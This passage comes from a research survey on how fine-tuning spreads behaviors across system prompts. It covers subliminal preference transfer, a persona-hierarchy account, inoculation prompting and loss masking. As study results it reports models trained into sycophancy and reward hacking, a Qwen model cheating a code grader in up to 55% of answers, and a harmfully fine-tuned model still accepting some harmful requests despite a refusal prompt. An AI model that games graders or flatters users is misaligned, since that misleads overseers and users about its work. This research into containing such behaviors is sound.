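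Students can also learn a preference related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers, such as colors or cities. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For instance, when the teacher preferred emerald, training raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A test that counts only the teacher's preferred answer may therefore understate what the student has learned.

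### The Persona Hierarchy Model

The wolf preference stayed with its training prompt, but other behaviors spread widely. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an explanation. In this account, a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no special system message, and this persona influences the model's answers under every prompt. A particular prompt can also bring out a local persona. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default and the behavior spreads, but if the persona is distant, the behavior mostly stays with that prompt.

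They measure how narrowly a behavior spreads by

$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average } B(\text{other prompts}),$$

where $B$ is the rate of the behavior. For example, they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so $\Delta$ is 16.6 points.

The first prediction is that $\Delta$ grows with the distance between the training persona and the default. To measure this distance before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues gave the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token. They then trained 120 models, covering 15 system prompts, four behaviors and two starting models. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong solutions (sycophancy) and reward hacking. The correlation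 between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model, under a prompt describing a playful mentor, to continue web texts as it would with no system message. Then they taught it a behavior under the same prompt. The last three columns give $\Delta$ in points.

| Preparation before teaching the behavior | Distance to default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
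|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt trained to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prompt trained to match a "competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated prompts trained to match | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default made all three behaviors spread more. In the last row, extra training alone lowered $\Delta$ by 9 points for sycophancy and raised it by 7.5 for reward hacking, while the distance hardly changed. Matching the default lowered $\Delta$ by about 20 points for each of these two behaviors, a clearly larger change.

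The account also predicts that protecting the default persona should confine a behavior to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty on changes to the model's answers when it had no system message. With the penalty, the goblin-trained Qwen model mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under its training prompt but only 4.5% under others.

Their analysis of activations fits the result for "Qwen". They replaced the trained model's activations at certain tokens with those of the original model. Narrow behaviors depended more on the system prompt's tokens, while broad behaviors depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation.

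The wolf preference is harder to explain with this theory. The Qwen prompt is that model's default, so a behavior learned under it should spread widely, but students trained with it showed almost no increase in preference for wolves under the other prompts. The theory's tests used more obvious behaviors and different models, and Zhao and colleagues present distance only as a guide to which prompts lead to narrower learning. Perhaps a weak signal in numbers can become tied to one word in a way that a trained habit of mentioning goblins does not.

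### Different prompts on purpose

Some researchers use a mismatch between training and test prompts as a safety measure. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues studied chat models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. They recommended training without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used. This preserved safety better than using the same template at both stages.

A safety prompt added after fine-tuning on harmful data may only partly restore refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system message, to accept harmful requests. The model accepted none before this training and all of them after it. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%.

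Inoculation prompting, which several teams introduced in 2025, reverses the arrangement. The training examples include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and the developers remove the instruction after training. The instruction makes the behavior less surprising to the model, so training should change the weights less. In the Persona Hierarchy Model, an instruction to misbehave would also probably bring out a persona far from the default, which should keep the behavior local.

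For numbers from a prompted teacher, the first argument is almost exact. If the student trains with the teacher's own system prompt $s^*$, its answer probabilities already equal the teacher's, and the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s^*)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, s^*)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, s^*) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

All that is left to learn comes from chance and the filtering of answers. Egan and colleagues point out the drawback that developers have to know the trait before they can write the instruction.

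Inoculation worked less well in a test with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose grader it could cheat. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt. When the training prompt encouraged cheating, it still cheated in 23% of answers when tested with no system message and in 39% to 45% under three other test prompts, with large differences between runs. Penalizing changes to the default persona cut cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

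This doesn't contradict the earlier result from Jose and Stastny, whose training prompt kept a model from becoming more broadly misaligned as it learned to cheat. They measured what else the model learned, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself. Reinforcement learning also differs from training on fixed examples, because an instruction to cheat can make the model cheat more often and so earn more reward for cheating.

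### Which turns count toward the loss

A system prompt affects what the model reads during training. The loss mask determines which parts of the conversation it learns to write. With no mask, the loss is a sum over the roles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{system}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{assistant}}.$$

In the conversation about the sky, training on assistant turns alone teaches the model to answer the user's questions. Training on user turns alone teaches it to ask "What color is the sky?" and then "And at sunset?", which suits a model that will play the user in tests of other systems. Training on all tokens teaches both, but long messages can dominate the loss. If a user message has 190 tokens and the answer has 10, the answer supplies 5% of the loss terms from those two messages.

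Training can change how the model processes text even when that text is masked from the loss. The answer tokens draw on earlier tokens through attention, so the gradient flows back to the weights that process them. The model can therefore learn to associate a preference with a fixed system prompt, even if none of the prompt's tokens count toward the loss.

An assistant-only mask gives the model no direct training in what users say, so it might be expected to leave the model's predictions about users unchanged. Nguyen tested this in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (September 2026), using a method that Marks and colleagues had proposed. The user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the message stops just before the result. The model then predicts whether the user will write "heads" or "tails". Nguyen used 100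 pairs of tasks and varied their order and which side of the coin went with each task.

A neutral predictor would give each task a probability of 50%. Base models came close to this, but most instruct models favored the harmless task. Qwen2.5-14B gave the harmless task about 83% and the harmful task about 17%, a gap of 66 points. In six instruct models, the bias tended to be larger for the harmful tasks that the assistant itself was least likely to choose.

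Nguyen then tested public LoRA adapters trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice. Their training covered only assistant turns, and the user messages were ordinary requests. The table shows the bias for Llama 3.1 8B, measured as the probability of the harmless side minus that of the harmful side.

| Additional training | Bias toward the harmless task |
|---|---|
| None | +0.08 |
| Bad medical advice | −0.01 |
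| Bad sports advice | −0.14 |
| Bad financial advice | −0.17 |

Fine-tuning on assistant messages can therefore reverse the model's predictions of user messages. The effect was weaker in larger models. The bias fell sharply but stayed positive in Qwen2.5-14B, and it fell only modestly in Qwen2.5-32B.

However, training on assistant answers doesn't always create this bias. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct showed no bias after supervised fine-tuning, but developed it at the next stage, which trained the model to favor the better of two chat answers. A related OLMo model, trained on answer pairs that were ranked by the quality of their reasoning instead, never developed it.

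Nguyen suggests that training either extends the assistant's character beyond its own turns or builds the assistant's preferences into the model's predictions in general. The results fit both explanations. The experiments also did not vary which messages counted toward the loss. Repeating the bad-advice training with loss on the ordinary user messages as well would show whether training the model directly to predict harmless users keeps the bias from reversing.
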